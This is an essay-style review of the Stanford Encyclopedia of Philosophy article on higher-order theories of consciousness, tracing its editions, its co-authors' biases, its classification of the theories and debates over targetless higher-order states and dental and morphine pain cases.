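# The Stanford Encyclopedia Article "Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness" by Peter Carruthers and Rocco Gennaro

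## The article, its authors and its use as a reference

*Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* is a survey article by the philosophers Peter Carruthers and Rocco Gennaro in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a free online reference work in which specialists write and update the entries. Carruthers published the first version in April 2001, and the current text dates from January 2026. The article covers a family of theories about the difference between conscious and unconscious mental states. For example, a person can resent a friend for months before noticing the resentment. Higher-order theorists hold that a mental state is conscious when its owner has a further mental state about it, either a thought about it or something like a perception of it.

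### Kinds of consciousness

The word "conscious" means different things when applied to creatures and to mental states. A creature is conscious when it is awake, and it is conscious *of* something when it perceives it. Carruthers and Gennaro give the example of a mouse that stays in its hole because it sees the cat outside. Higher-order theories are mainly about the consciousness of mental states, such as pains and beliefs.

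But does the mouse need a *conscious* perception of the cat to be conscious of it? Carruthers and Gennaro leave this open and recommend that philosophers stop describing creatures as conscious of things, which they think would lose nothing. This advice fits awkwardly with their main argument, which depends on people being aware of their own states. In the Scholarpedia article *Higher-order theories of consciousness* (2008), David Rosenthal, who developed the best-known higher-order thought theory, and Josh Weisberg argue that a subliminal perception makes a person conscious of a stimulus even though the perception itself is unconscious. Otherwise, they say, the perception could not influence what the person does. They need this answer because explaining conscious states as the ones we are conscious of would be circular if being conscious of something always required a conscious state.

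There are also different kinds of conscious state. A state is phenomenally conscious when it is like something to be in it, as with feeling pain or seeing red. It is access-conscious when it is available to reasoning, decision or report, so access consciousness concerns what the state does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia article, most theorists think that a passing thought can be access-conscious without having any feel. They disagree about whether a state could have a feel without access, and disagree more sharply about whether what states do and represent can explain phenomenal consciousness, as higher-order theorists think. Some philosophers count a state as access-conscious if it is poised to affect decisions, while others require that a higher-order state represent it.

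Carruthers and Gennaro focus on phenomenal consciousness because it is the hardest kind of consciousness to explain. A theory might correctly predict which mental states people can report and still fail to explain why any of those states feels like anything.

The remaining distinction, between first-order and higher-order mental states, gives the theories their name. A first-order state is about the world or the body, such as a perception of red. A higher-order state is about another mental state of the same person, such as the thought that one is seeing red. First-order theorists, among them Fred Dretske and Michael Tye, try to explain consciousness using first-order states alone. On their view, a perception of red is conscious when its content is finely detailed and available to guide thought and action. Carruthers and Gennaro grant that this explains why experience seems indescribable,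 since people can tell apart many more shades of red than they have concepts for. Higher-order theorists accept that explanation but think it is incomplete.

Both camps explain consciousness through representation, and many in both hope that neuroscience will later explain representation. This plan works only if a state can represent something without already being conscious. The philosopher John Searle denies this, and anyone who agrees with him will reject the whole family of theories from the start.

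### The argument from awareness

The case for a higher-order theory begins with the observation that most kinds of mental state, perhaps all, seem to occur both consciously and unconsciously. Almost everyone now accepts this for beliefs and desires; for example, a problem can seem to solve itself overnight. The claim is more contentious for perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia article uses David Armstrong's case of the absent-minded driver, who "comes to" after miles of daydreaming and must have been seeing the road, or the car would have crashed. A clinical counterpart is blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex guess accurately about things they report not seeing. If perceptions occur both ways, something other than being a perception must make some of them conscious.

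One natural view is that a conscious state is one its subject is in some way aware of being in. Philosophers call this the transitivity principle. It is appealing because a state of which a person is wholly unaware seems plainly unconscious. Rosenthal and Weisberg add that experimenters already work this way, since they do not generally count a perception as conscious if the participant is unaware of it.

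William Lycan turned the principle into a short argument in 2001. Gennaro sets it out in another reference work, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, roughly as follows:

1. If a mental state is conscious, its subject is aware of being in that state.
2. To be aware of something is to have a mental state directed at that thing.
3. A mental state is directed at a thing only if it represents that thing.
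4. So awareness of a mental state is a representation of that state.
5. So a conscious state is one that another of the subject's mental states represents.

Dretske rejects the opening premise. He holds that a state is conscious when it makes its owner aware of *something*, such as a tree, whether or not the owner is aware of the state. Rosenthal and Weisberg object that subliminal perceptions do that too. Dretske later added that a perception is conscious only if the person can cite it as a reason for doing something. Rosenthal and Weisberg reply that citing a perception requires being aware of it, which brings back the transitivity principle. This reply is weaker than it looks, because Dretske requires only that the person *could* cite the perception, and Rosenthal insists elsewhere, against Carruthers, that being disposed to think about a thing does not amount to being aware of it.

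Lycan devised the step from awareness to representation but no longer defends it. In 2014 he and Wesley Sauret argued that people may become aware of their states through attention, which selects a state without representing it. If so, premise 2 is false and the conclusion does not follow, even for someone who accepts the transitivity principle. Gennaro replies in the Internet Encyclopedia that Sauret and Lycan do not explain this other kind of awareness in enough detail. That is a fair objection to their alternative, but it does not show that premise 2 is true.

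The word "another" in the conclusion is also unsupported. The earlier steps establish at most that something represents the conscious state, and the state could represent itself. Self-representational theories, which Carruthers and Gennaro treat alongside the higher-order theories proper, hold that it does.

Higher-order theories also seem to face a regress. If a conscious state needs a thought about it, and that thought must itself be conscious, then it needs a further thought, and so on. The standard reply is that the higher-order thought is usually unconscious. Carruthers and Gennaro (2026) illustrate this with a diagram, which they describe in words in *Supplement to Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*. When someone attends to the world, an unconscious higher-order thought accompanies the conscious perception. When someone introspects, that thought becomes conscious because there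 is an unconscious third-order thought about it. In both cases, the series stops one level above the highest conscious state.

Awareness of a mental state is still not enough to make it conscious. Suppose a patient infers, from what his psychiatrist has pointed out, that he wants to kill his boss. He is now aware of the desire, but he may not feel it at all. He knows about it much as he might know about a stranger's desire. If the transitivity principle were a complete account, this desire would be conscious. Higher-order theorists therefore add that the awareness must not come from conscious inference.

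Gennaro concedes in the Internet Encyclopedia that the condition serves mainly to rule out counterexamples of this kind, which raises the suspicion that it is ad hoc. Rosenthal and Weisberg give it some independent support. They argue that the awareness must *seem* direct to the person, but may rest on an inference the person does not notice. Unconscious higher-order thoughts would make the awareness seem direct, because a person who is unaware of having a thought is also unaware of how it arose.

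Rosenthal (2026), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, treats the principle more modestly, as a necessary condition and a common-sense way of picking out what needs explaining before any theory is proposed. On that reading, a first-order theorist could accept it too, and some do allow that people are in some way aware of all their conscious states. The disagreement is then over whether that awareness *makes* the state conscious. Robert Kirk, for example, holds that conscious perceptions are the ones available to belief and thought, while unconscious ones guide movement, and he explains this difference without appealing to a higher-order state.

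### The authors

Carruthers, of the University of Maryland, developed a higher-order theory in books published in 2000 and 2005. On this theory, an experience is conscious when it enters a short-term memory store from which it can cause higher-order thoughts about itself, even if no such thought occurs. He has since given up all higher-order theories in favour of a first-order one.

Gennaro, of the University of Southern Indiana, has defended higher-order thought theory since publishing a book in 1996, and at greatest length in *The Consciousness Paradox* (2012). In his version, the higher-order thought is part of the conscious state, whereas Rosenthal treats it as a separate state.

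Carruthers and Gennaro disagreed in print long before they wrote together. In a chapter of his anthology *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (2004), Gennaro replied to Carruthers and another critic, Joseph Levine. In the Internet Encyclopedia entry, Gennaro also objects that Carruthers's old theory separates conscious from unconscious states purely by what they do, which is the fault higher-order theorists find in first-order views. Gennaro calls this the theory's most serious problem.

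The Stanford Encyclopedia article ought to be fairer than one written by either Carruthers or Gennaro alone. Carruthers used to defend a higher-order theory and no longer has one to protect, while Gennaro still defends one and has every reason to see that replies to objections are heard. But the arrangement is lopsided, because Gennaro is responsible for updating and maintaining the article "as of the 2020 update", according to an acknowledgment at the end. The bibliography of the 2026 version lists ten works that Gennaro wrote or edited and seven under Rosenthal's name alone, although most of the literature discusses Rosenthal's theory. These counts don't prove that the discussion is biased, but they are a reason to check how the article treats Gennaro's own variant.

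The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Guidelines and Policies for Entry Content* ask for neutral surveys whose balance matches that of the literature. They forbid authors from using an entry to showcase their own work and tell them to cite themselves sparingly. The editors are responsible for enforcing these rules.

### Editions and refereeing

Carruthers's original text is dated 3 April 2001. Between the Spring 2007 and Winter 2010 editions, he rewrote it and added self-representational theories as a fourth main option. He revised it again, still as sole author, on 15 August 2011 and 29 August 2016. Gennaro's name first appears with the revision of 2 September 2020. The latest revision, Carruthers and Gennaro's (2026) *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, is dated 9 January and changed both the main text and the bibliography. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *What's New*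 (2026) does not list the article among its updates from 17 August to 18 November. Since 2011, revisions have come four to just over five years apart, close to the interval of four or five years given in the guidelines.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, members of its editorial board referee every new entry and every substantive update before publication. That is more scrutiny than most online reference works get. The referees check whether a survey is competent and fair, not whether the theories in it are correct.

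Every quarter the encyclopedia also saves a fixed copy of all its entries, under a name such as "Fall 2020 Edition", and it tells authors to cite only these copies. The live page keeps the same address when it is revised, so a citation that gives only the title may lead readers to a different version from the one the citing author read.

The risk applies to this article because its section on the motivation for higher-order theories has changed in substance. In both 2001 and 2016, Carruthers wrote there that a person's belief can be the object of another of their beliefs without being phenomenally conscious, because only perceptions and states resembling them, such as mental images and bodily sensations, qualify. By 2020, the condition about conscious inference had replaced that passage, with a desire as the example. The section also now named the transitivity principle, whereas in 2016 it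 had credited only Lycan's "simple argument". Citing the article on whether beliefs and desires can be phenomenally conscious will therefore support different claims depending on the edition.

### Citations and other reference entries

The available figures on the article's use are modest and hard to interpret. PhilArchive, an index and repository of philosophy papers, lists it as Carruthers (2008), *Higher-order theories of consciousness*. In February 2025 that record showed 184 downloads and 41 citing works. The download figure includes only those PhilArchive counted, and most readers presumably go straight to the encyclopedia. The citation figure includes only works in the index, and may well miss references to the later joint editions because the record is dated 2008 and names only Carruthers.

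Specialists who build their own theories cite the article, as do philosophers working on neighbouring problems. The citing works include Joseph LeDoux and Richard Brown's *A Higher-Order Theory of Emotional Consciousness* (2017), which extends the approach to emotions; Brown's *The HOROR Theory of Phenomenal Consciousness* (2015), which proposes a new higher-order theory; and a 2011 paper by Manolo Martínez on the painfulness of pain. However, a citation of a survey usually points readers to background and seldom shows that the citing author accepts the survey's judgments.

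General readers often encounter the article secondhand and in an old version. Wikipedia's page on higher-order theories cites the August 2011 revision fourteen times, more than any other source. That revision dates from nine years before Gennaro became co-author. The *higher order overview* on Closer To Truth, a website about consciousness and other large questions, cites the article as "Carruthers, 2020", omitting Gennaro even though he joined that year.

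Defenders of higher-order theories have written entries on the subject for several other reference works. Gennaro's entry in the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* overlaps so closely with the Stanford article, even sharing the example of the murderous desire and the psychiatrist, that their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Brown's entry in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* divides the theories differently. In their Scholarpedia entry, Rosenthal and Weisberg argue openly for distinct higher-order thoughts over the rival versions. They returned to the subject in *Higher-order theories of consciousness* (Weisberg and Rosenthal, 2025), written for an Elsevier reference work on consciousness.

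The most recent survey is Rosenthal's entry of April 2026 in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. It is short and partisan. Rosenthal calls the objection from misrepresentation, the worry that a higher-order state might describe its target wrongly, "arguably misguided". The entry's suggestions for further reading include Gennaro's anthology but not the Stanford article. Of everyone who wrote these surveys, only Carruthers has concluded that the theories are false.

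## How the article sorts the theories

A person who sees a red light and a blindsight patient who correctly guesses that it is red both perceive red, but only the sighted person's perception is conscious. Carruthers and Gennaro sort higher-order theories by what each would add to the unconscious perception to make it conscious. They define a phenomenally conscious state broadly, as one that is, or is disposed to be, the object of a certain sort of higher-order representation. The theories differ on whether this representation is like a perception or like a thought, and, if it is a thought, whether it must occur or only be able to occur. They also differ on whether the higher-order representation is separate from the perception of red or part of the same state.

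### Perception or thought

Inner-sense theorists think the higher-order state is like a perception. They hold that people have senses that scan the world and the body, and a further faculty that scans what those senses produce. As Carruthers and Gennaro define the theory, a state is conscious when it has non-conceptual content (content more finely detailed than the person's concepts) and is the target of a higher-order state that also has non-conceptual content. When someone consciously sees red, the scan produces a second representation, *seems red*, as detailed as the original. The further faculty doesn't scan the blindsight patient's perception, so nothing seems red to him.

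The article traces this view to John Locke and names David Armstrong and William Lycan as its main modern defenders. Rosenthal disputes the link to Locke in his 2026 entry, arguing that Locke thought all mental states were conscious and so had no difference between conscious and unconscious states to explain.

Lycan preferred higher-order perception to higher-order thought because people can notice more in their experience than they have concepts for. Weisberg and Rosenthal answer that comparative concepts such as "lighter than" let a person think about a vast range of colours without a separate concept for each. This answer works better for two shades side by side than for one shade seen alone.

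Inner sense would also help explain why people can imagine someone who behaves exactly as if in pain but feels nothing. Some philosophers infer from this that feelings must be non-physical. If inner sense presents experiences directly, though, a person could learn to recognise her own experience of red much as she learned to recognise red, without relying on beliefs about what the experience represents or does. She could then imagine the experience without its usual causes and effects even if it were entirely physical.

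Dretske objected that each outer sense has its own kind of feel, while inner sense seems to have none. Someone who attends closely to her experience of a red rose finds only the redness of the rose. Carruthers and Gennaro think this objection begs the question, because it assumes that seeing the rose feels like something before inner sense scans the perception. An inner-sense theorist can say that the scan gives the perception its feel, and that the scan has no feel of its own because nothing scans it.

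Carruthers's objection from 2000 is harder to answer. An inner scanner would be a physical device that could detect only events in the brain, and it would have to work out from them, in full detail, what the person was experiencing. That would make it almost as complicated as the visual system. Organs that complicated need an evolutionary explanation, and the best one proposed is that inner sense helped our ancestors understand and manipulate one another.

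Up to 2020, the Stanford Encyclopedia article objected that this suggestion presupposes creatures that already have higher-order thoughts, since inner sense would serve those thoughts. If such thoughts can explain consciousness by themselves, inner sense is unnecessary. The 2026 version omits this objection, so it mentions the best evolutionary story without explaining why it fails. Even with the objection restored, the argument is not conclusive, because inner sense and higher-order thought might have evolved together.

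Lycan gave up the theory in 2014 for a different reason, an argument about attention that he made with Wesley Sauret. Gennaro recounts in the Internet Encyclopedia that Lycan and Armstrong had described the inner scanner as a kind of attention. But Lycan and Sauret found that, according to the leading psychological and neurological theories, attention does not represent anything. They cite Jesse Prinz, who thinks attention is a process connecting first-order states to working memory. Lycan therefore kept the scanner's function but dropped the representation that had made his theory a higher-order one.

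### Actual and possible thoughts

The evolution of higher-order thoughts is easier to explain. A creature that can think about its experiences can learn when to distrust them and can deceive others by creating false appearances. If it can also think about beliefs and desires, it can correct its own reasoning and predict what others will do.

Actualist theory, whose main proponent is Rosenthal, relies on higher-order thoughts instead of a scanner. Carruthers and Gennaro define a conscious state, on this theory, as one that causes a higher-order thought about itself without inference. For example, a perception of red becomes conscious when it causes the thought "I am seeing red". The thought itself is normally unconscious.

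Rosenthal's view is looser than this. He allows unconscious inference to produce the thought, as when someone unconsciously registers the spring in her step and concludes that she is cheerful. He also appears to allow a conscious experience when the thought's target does not exist. Carruthers and Gennaro reasonably call both claims optional for an actualist. But their definition requires the target to cause the thought, so it excludes some cases that Rosenthal, the theory's main proponent, accepts.

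Rich scenes are a problem for actualists. Someone looking down on a city from a high window seems to be conscious of trees, roads, buildings, moving cars and the colour of the sky all at once. If her perception of one red car needs a higher-order thought to be conscious, so do her other perceptions. She would need either a huge number of thoughts or a few immensely complicated ones. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and it is hard to see what all this unconscious thinking would be for.

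Actualists can reply that the richness is partly an illusion. Daniel Dennett holds that different regions of the brain process fragments of a scene in parallel and never assemble them into one complete conscious picture. An actualist can add that a fragment becomes conscious only when something probes it and prompts a thought about it. The person finds conscious detail wherever she attends, so she supposes it was there all along. Carruthers and Gennaro cite supporting experiments in which people fail to notice sizeable changes in an image they are looking at. Weisberg and Rosenthal add that people overestimate how much they can see away from the centre of their gaze, and that they can represent a dense grove as a group without representing each tree.

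These findings shrink the problem, but it is hard to say by how much. A person might miss a change because she never compared the two versions of the image, even if she was conscious of both in full. Experiences at the centre of attention can also be rich. Carruthers and Gennaro give the example of becoming absorbed in the colours and textures of a Van Gogh painting, which few people could begin to describe. They conclude that the objection has not refuted actualist theory. Carruthers was less sympathetic in his 2016 text, where he called it "doubtful" that the reply could account for such experiences. In the joint editions, he and Gennaro write that it is "difficult to know". The point about unnoticed changes first appeared in 2020, when Gennaro joined.

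Dispositionalist theory, which Carruthers used to defend, avoids this problem. It requires only that the perception of red be available to cause such a thought without inference, and perceptions of everything in the city scene can be available at once.

To explain how a thought that never happens could make seeing red feel like something, Carruthers used consumer semantics, a theory of content he took from Ruth Millikan. According to this theory, what a state represents depends partly on what the systems that use it are ready to do with it. When a perception of red reaches the system people use to understand minds, that system, which has the concept of an experience, is ready to treat the perception as an experience of red. This readiness gives the perception a second content, so that it represents *seems red* as well as *red*. For this reason, Carruthers also called his view dual-content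 theory.

Carruthers and Gennaro illustrate the idea with a device for blind people, developed by Paul Bach-y-Rita, that turns video camera images into patterns of electrical stimulation on the back or tongue. At first, users feel only a gentle tickling. If they can move the camera themselves, they eventually begin to perceive objects in space, such as a ball coming towards them. The device delivers the same kind of stimulation as before, so Carruthers and Gennaro attribute the change to the systems for planning and action, which have learned to interpret the stimulation differently.

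This is good evidence that use affects content, but it does not show that use can give a perception the *higher-order* content Carruthers needed, because the users came to perceive objects, not their own perceptions. The example also involves systems that were actually using the signals, whereas his theory requires only that a system be ready to use them.

Dual-content theory has an advantage over inner sense theory. On inner sense theory, a faulty scanner could produce *seems orange* from a perception of red, and the person would then be inclined to judge both that the light is red and that it seems orange. This apparently never happens, and Carruthers's dual-content theory rules it out because *seems red* derives from *red*. But anyone who accepts his theory must reject pure input theories of content, on which a state's content depends only on what causes it or what information it carries.

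Rosenthal objects that a disposition does not make anyone aware of anything, just as being disposed to see something is not seeing it. Weisberg and Rosenthal add that people are disposed to become aware of too many things for all of them to be conscious. Someone asked about her left foot will immediately notice how it feels, although the feeling may not have been conscious a moment earlier. The short-term memory store in Carruthers's version might help answer this objection, if the feeling enters it only when the question draws attention to the foot.

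Carruthers and Gennaro reply to Rosenthal with an example from Dennett. Most people know that wild zebras don't wear overcoats, even if they have never thought about it, because they would agree at once if asked. But this shows only that some knowledge is dispositional. Knowing about zebras in this way doesn't feel like anything, and Carruthers needed a kind of awareness that explains feeling. The 2020 edition also contained a better reply, which the 2026 text omits. According to that reply, the perception already has the content *seems red*, which makes the person aware of seeing red. The content is actual even though it depends on a disposition. This answers Rosenthal if consumer semantics is true.

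Carruthers abandoned the theory in 2017, when he answered his own main arguments against first-order theories and concluded that the difference between conscious and unconscious states does not require anything higher-order. He had earlier rejected first-order theories because he thought they could not account for the dual content of conscious experience, according to a Metapsychology review of his collected essays. The Stanford article reports his 2017 conclusion but not how he answered the arguments, an odd omission in a survey he co-wrote.

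The change may have been smaller than it sounds. According to the article, a perception might become available to higher-order thought through "global broadcast", which sends it to many systems at once, including those for inference, memory and planning. If someone accepts this but no longer thinks the system for understanding minds plays a special role, their view is close to a first-order theory. Carruthers still thinks the dispositionalist theory is better than the actualist one.

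### One state or two

Inner-sense and actualist theories both posit two states, either of which could occur without the other. Self-representational theorists, who draw on Franz Brentano, reject this and hold that a conscious state in some sense represents itself to the person who has it.

In identity versions, a single perception represents both the red light and the seeing of it. Uriah Kriegel finds such accounts scientifically mysterious, but Robert Van Gulick may offer an explanation. He thinks the brain broadcasts the perception widely and builds it into a model of the self and its surroundings, which gives the perception its element of seeming. Carruthers and Gennaro are unsure whether he identifies the perception with the resulting global state or treats it as one component of that state. If he treats it as a component, his theory is a part-whole version.

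In part-whole versions, the conscious state is a complex whose parts are a perception and a higher-order element. In the simplest version, Gennaro's wide intrinsicality view, the perception of red and the unconscious thought "I am seeing red" belong to a single complex state, and that state is conscious. This is very close to Rosenthal's theory, and Carruthers and Gennaro admit that it is not always clear what combining the two achieves. Gennaro answers that it better reflects the interplay between the senses and concepts. Rosenthal is unconvinced because the supposedly single state would still have two distinct factors.

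Kriegel tries to make the unity more substantial by arguing that a real psychological process must integrate the two parts, so that the whole has causal powers that the pair would lack. Carruthers and Gennaro suggest how this might work, using the drawing that can look like a duck or a rabbit. Someone may at first see only curved lines. When she applies the concept *rabbit*, the figure acquires a front and a back, and she has one perception that represents both the lines and a rabbit. In the same way, applying the concept *seeing* to a perception of red might produce a single state that represents both red and the fact that she is seeing it.

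Kriegel also claims that a faint, inattentive self-awareness accompanies every conscious state. Gennaro doubts that anyone absorbed in putting together a bookcase has it. The article offers no way to settle the disagreement, because each side appeals to how experience seems.

Vincent Picciuto pointed out that nothing in Kriegel's theory prevents a perception of green from being joined to the judgment "I am experiencing yellow". The 2016 text added that Kriegel would then have to say which colour the experience felt like, since it surely could not feel like both. Picciuto replaces the judgment with a higher-order concept that quotes the perception, and so contains it, just as a sentence that quotes a word contains that word. The concept doesn't describe the perception, so it can't describe it wrongly. The 2026 text adds that the higher-order thought "merely 'points to'" its target. This blurs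 the proposal, because a person can point at the wrong thing, while a quotation always includes the word it quotes.

### Theories that fit badly

Several theories fall under more than one branch of the tree that the three questions seem to form. The table gives the answers for five of them.

| Theory | Form of the higher-order element | Must a higher-order thought or perception occur? | Separate from the perception of red? |
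|---|---|---|---|
| Inner sense (Lycan, until 2014) | Perception | Yes | Yes |
| Actualist (Rosenthal) | Thought | Yes | Yes |
| Dual-content (Carruthers, until 2017) | Non-conceptual content, due to possible thoughts | No | No |
| Wide intrinsicality (Gennaro) | Thought | Yes | No, both are parts of one state |
| Quotational (Picciuto) | Concept containing the perception | Yes, as a concept | No, both are parts of one state |

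Dual-content theory fits three of the article's four types. Carruthers and Gennaro discuss it as a dispositionalist theory and as an identity version of self-representation. It could also go under higher-order perception, because the content *seems red* is non-conceptual, like the output of an inner sense. Gennaro notes in the Internet Encyclopedia that Carruthers himself classed the theory that way.

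Armstrong is also hard to place. The article lists him as one of the main defenders of inner-sense theory, which it defines as requiring the higher-order state to be non-conceptual. But according to Rosenthal, Armstrong held that perceiving is simply a matter of conceptual content. If so, his theory does not meet the article's definition.

The article gives Richard Brown's theory no heading of its own and discusses it only among the replies to objections. Brown holds that the higher-order state determines what an experience is like whether or not its target exists. The three questions don't distinguish his theory from Rosenthal's.

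Brown's (2019) *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry, *Consciousness, Higher-Order Theories of*, sorts the theories mainly by which state determines what an experience is like. In relational theories, a higher-order thought makes the first-order state conscious. In joint-determination theories, the first-order and higher-order contents belong to the same state; these theories divide into "same-order" and "split-level" models by how they handle misrepresentation. In non-relational theories, such as Brown's own, the higher-order state determines what the experience is like. Brown treats theories based on mental quotation or direct acquaintance as non-standard, whereas the Stanford article counts one of these, Picciuto's, as self-representational.

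Brown's scheme suits the current debate better, since higher-order theorists now disagree mostly about misrepresentation and missing targets, but his summary of it does not mention dispositionalist theories. The Stanford scheme is more useful for understanding why each theory was proposed, because most of the theories respond to a difficulty in an earlier one.

### How the scheme changed

Early editions of the Stanford article sorted higher-order theories into three types: inner-sense, "non-dispositionalist" and dispositionalist. The name "non-dispositionalist" described Rosenthal's theory by a feature of Carruthers's theory that it lacked. Carruthers changed the name to "actualist" in the rewrite that added self-representational theories, which was finished by the Winter 2010 edition. He also loosened his definition of the dispositionalist type. The definition had required a special memory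 store, as his own theory did, but by 2016 it included the store only as a possibility.

The January 2026 revision added the word "hybrid" to the heading of the self-representational section and also describes Gennaro's theory as a hybrid view. His Internet Encyclopedia entry already had a section with nearly the same title.

The article has become less critical of Gennaro's theory. In 2016 Carruthers noted that the theory has to give up the intuition that a conscious state is one its subject is aware of, because the conscious state is the whole complex, but the thought inside it is about only one part, the perception of red. He also argued that part-whole theories are worse than his own at explaining how people can recognise their experiences without using the concept of experience. The 2020 version dropped both criticisms when Gennaro became co-author, and the 2026 version added the benefit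 he claims for his view.

This need not be favouritism. Carruthers had by then given up the theory that came out ahead in the comparison, and the 2020 revision cut other material too. The article also still includes the complaint that Gennaro's view offers no clear advantage over Rosenthal's. But the point about awareness is serious, because the case for higher-order theories starts from that intuition. Readers now have to go back to the 2016 edition to find the point.

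## Objections argued from imagined and reported cases

Suppose someone thinks "I am seeing red" but has no visual state at all, not even a hallucination, which would itself be a visual state. Is she having a conscious experience of red, and if so, which of her states is conscious? Philosophers call her thought a targetless higher-order state. Carruthers and Gennaro now discuss such states first among their further objections to higher-order theories, although the 2001 text did not mention them.

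Weisberg and Rosenthal present the problem as a contradiction. This person is aware of being in a state of seeing red, so by the transitivity principle that state should be conscious. But the state doesn't exist, so it can't be conscious, and she has no conscious state. However, she has the same thought as someone who really does see red. If that thought determines how things seem to her, she can't tell her situation from consciously seeing red, so she must have a conscious state after all.

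In 2011 the philosopher Ned Block argued that this problem makes higher-order theories incoherent when they are what he calls ambitious. The blog post *phenomenally hot* explains that a modest theory explains only what it is for a state to be conscious, and leaves open that a sensation might feel like something without being conscious in that sense. An ambitious theory also tries to explain the feeling. The theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia article are ambitious, because the article defines them as accounts of phenomenal consciousness.

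### Experience without a perception

Rosenthal and Weisberg answer that the person is having a conscious experience of red. In their view, consciousness is how a person's mind appears to her, and it appears to this person that she is seeing red. They hold that the conscious state is the seeing, even though it doesn't exist. They borrow Gilbert Harman's comparison with Macbeth, who is in one sense aware of a dagger although there is no dagger in front of him. Berger writes in *How Things Seem to Higher-Order Thought Theorists* (2017) that, on Rosenthal's view, such conscious states are merely notional.

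The idea of a conscious state that doesn't exist is consistent, though it sounds absurd, if being conscious is like being feared. A child can fear a monster that doesn't exist, because the fear depends only on how the child represents the world. But this view weakens the theory's original purpose, which was to distinguish a sighted person's perception of red from a blindsight patient's. If Rosenthal and Weisberg are right, the sighted person could have had the same experience without her perception. They can reply that the perception normally causes the higher-order thought, but that makes the perception a cause of the experience and not part of it.

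They also argue that the thought is never empty, because it refers to the person who has it, and because she will have some other mental state that could count as its badly described target. The first point doesn't help much, since the objection is that a perception is missing. The second raises a new difficulty, because if she has an itch and a memory of lunch, nothing in the thought "I am seeing red" makes it about one of them rather than the other.

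Weisberg and Rosenthal are more convincing on why the case seems impossible. People's awareness of their own experiences seems direct, so there seems to be no room for error. They also can't check that awareness independently, as they can check sight by touch. But a critic could accept that people make mistakes about their experiences and still deny that a mistaken thought can create one.

Richard Brown agrees that the person experiences red, but he avoids positing conscious states that don't exist. On his theory, the phenomenally conscious state is the higher-order representation itself, whether or not its target exists. He calls this the HOROR theory, for "higher-order representation of a representation". Carruthers and Gennaro object that the first-order state then plays no relevant role, although this is nearly as much of a problem for Rosenthal. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that on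 Brown's view it isn't like anything to be in pain, only to *represent* oneself as being in pain. They allow that the dispute may be about terminology.

In 2022 Rosenthal replied that Brown confuses a conscious state with something necessary for consciousness. Higher-order states are almost never conscious, he wrote, and "it's the first-order state that's qualitatively conscious". This is a good reply when the person actually sees red. But in the targetless case there is no first-order state, so Rosenthal must appeal to the notional state, which Brown's theory was meant to avoid.

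The Stanford article has changed how it describes this dispute. The 2023 edition presented Brown's reading, on which the theory does not require two related states, and added that this "seems to be Rosenthal's considered view in recent decades". The 2026 edition drops that remark and quotes Rosenthal's 2022 reply. The remark had some basis, because Rosenthal does think that a higher-order thought is enough for experience. In 2025 he and Weisberg also wrote that the thought's target is merely an intentional object (something represented, which may or may not exist), even when the thought is accurate. But he rejects Brown's further claim that the higher-order state is itself the conscious one. An earlier section of the 2026 edition says that Rosenthal "seems to think" the thought is sufficient, but the article never connects this with the reply it quotes.

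Philosophers noticed the ambiguity well before Brown's paper. *Higher-Order Thought and the Problem of Radical Confabulation* (2008) distinguishes a one-component reading of Rosenthal's theory from a two-component one. It argues that the two-component reading better fits his hopes for a scientific theory but seems unable to handle some extreme cases of confabulation, in which people sincerely report things that are false.

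Gennaro answers that the person has no experience of red, because a conscious state requires both a first-order state and a suitable thought about it. The article cites Wilberg (2010) for the same view. Gennaro points out that the thought is normally unconscious, so it makes little sense to call it phenomenally conscious on its own. He adds that higher-order theorists set out to explain what makes a first-order state conscious, so there must be such a state. Carruthers already favoured this answer in the 2010 edition, before Gennaro joined him, writing that an actualist "can—and perhaps should" require the first-order state.

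This answer is truest to the original purpose of the theory, but it has the awkward result that the person might sincerely say she sees red, for the same reason as someone who does see it, and yet have no experience at all. Weisberg and Rosenthal press this point. Her thought makes her aware of herself as seeing red, so a theorist who accepts the transitivity principle must explain why that awareness is not enough. Gennaro could reply that the principle covers only states a person is really in, but he would still have to explain what the perception adds to how things are for her.

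Berger argued in 2014 that consciousness is primarily a property of persons, not of mental states. On this view, the person is conscious in the way that someone seeing red is, and there is no need to find a conscious state. This removes the contradiction, but it also gives up much of what the theory was supposed to explain, which was the difference between conscious and unconscious states.

Rosenthal, Brown and Berger all think that the thought is enough for the person to have an experience of red, but they differ over what to call conscious. Gennaro and Wilberg disagree with them about whether the person has any experience, so a real case of a targetless thought could count for or against their view, though it could not settle the dispute among the other three.

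### Two reports of pain

Lycan and Rosenthal both accepted that targetless states can occur, and each offered a real example involving pain. Rosenthal described dental patients who feel pain during drilling although the relevant nerves are dead. Fear and the drill's noise and vibration apparently lead them to think they are in pain. Once the dentist explains that the nerves are dead, they notice only the sound and vibration. Rosenthal concludes that the thought alone produced a conscious experience of pain.

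Carruthers and Gennaro suggest instead that the patients might be vividly imagining pain, or that their expectation of pain might cause a real first-order pain. The 2010 edition offered only the first explanation, and the 2018 edition has both. The second seems more plausible, because a dead nerve in a tooth removes the usual cause of the pain but doesn't prevent the brain from producing pain in some other way. The review *Effects of psychological state on pain perception in the dental environment* describes imaging studies in which attention, emotion and placebos altered activity in pain pathways. These studies show that a patient's state of mind can change first-order pain, but not that fear can produce pain with no signal from the tooth, as the second explanation requires.

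The patients' recovery doesn't settle the question either. Learning that the nerves are dead would remove the thought "I am in pain", but it would also remove the expectation of pain and any reason to imagine it. A better test would be to record brain activity in such a patient while the drilling still hurt. Roughly this kind of recording is possible. *Different Brain Responses to Pain and Its Expectation in the Dental Chair* (2015) reports cortical activity measured with near-infrared light in 21 patients while cold was applied to a hypersensitive tooth. Those teeth could still hurt in the ordinary way, though, so the study does not test Rosenthal's claim.

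Lycan gives the example of patients on morphine who say their pain feels just as it did before but they no longer care about it. He suggests that the first-order pain may be gone while it still seems to them that they are in pain. Carruthers and Gennaro offer no rival explanation, but an obvious one is that morphine removes the distress and leaves the sensation. The patients would then be right about how they feel.

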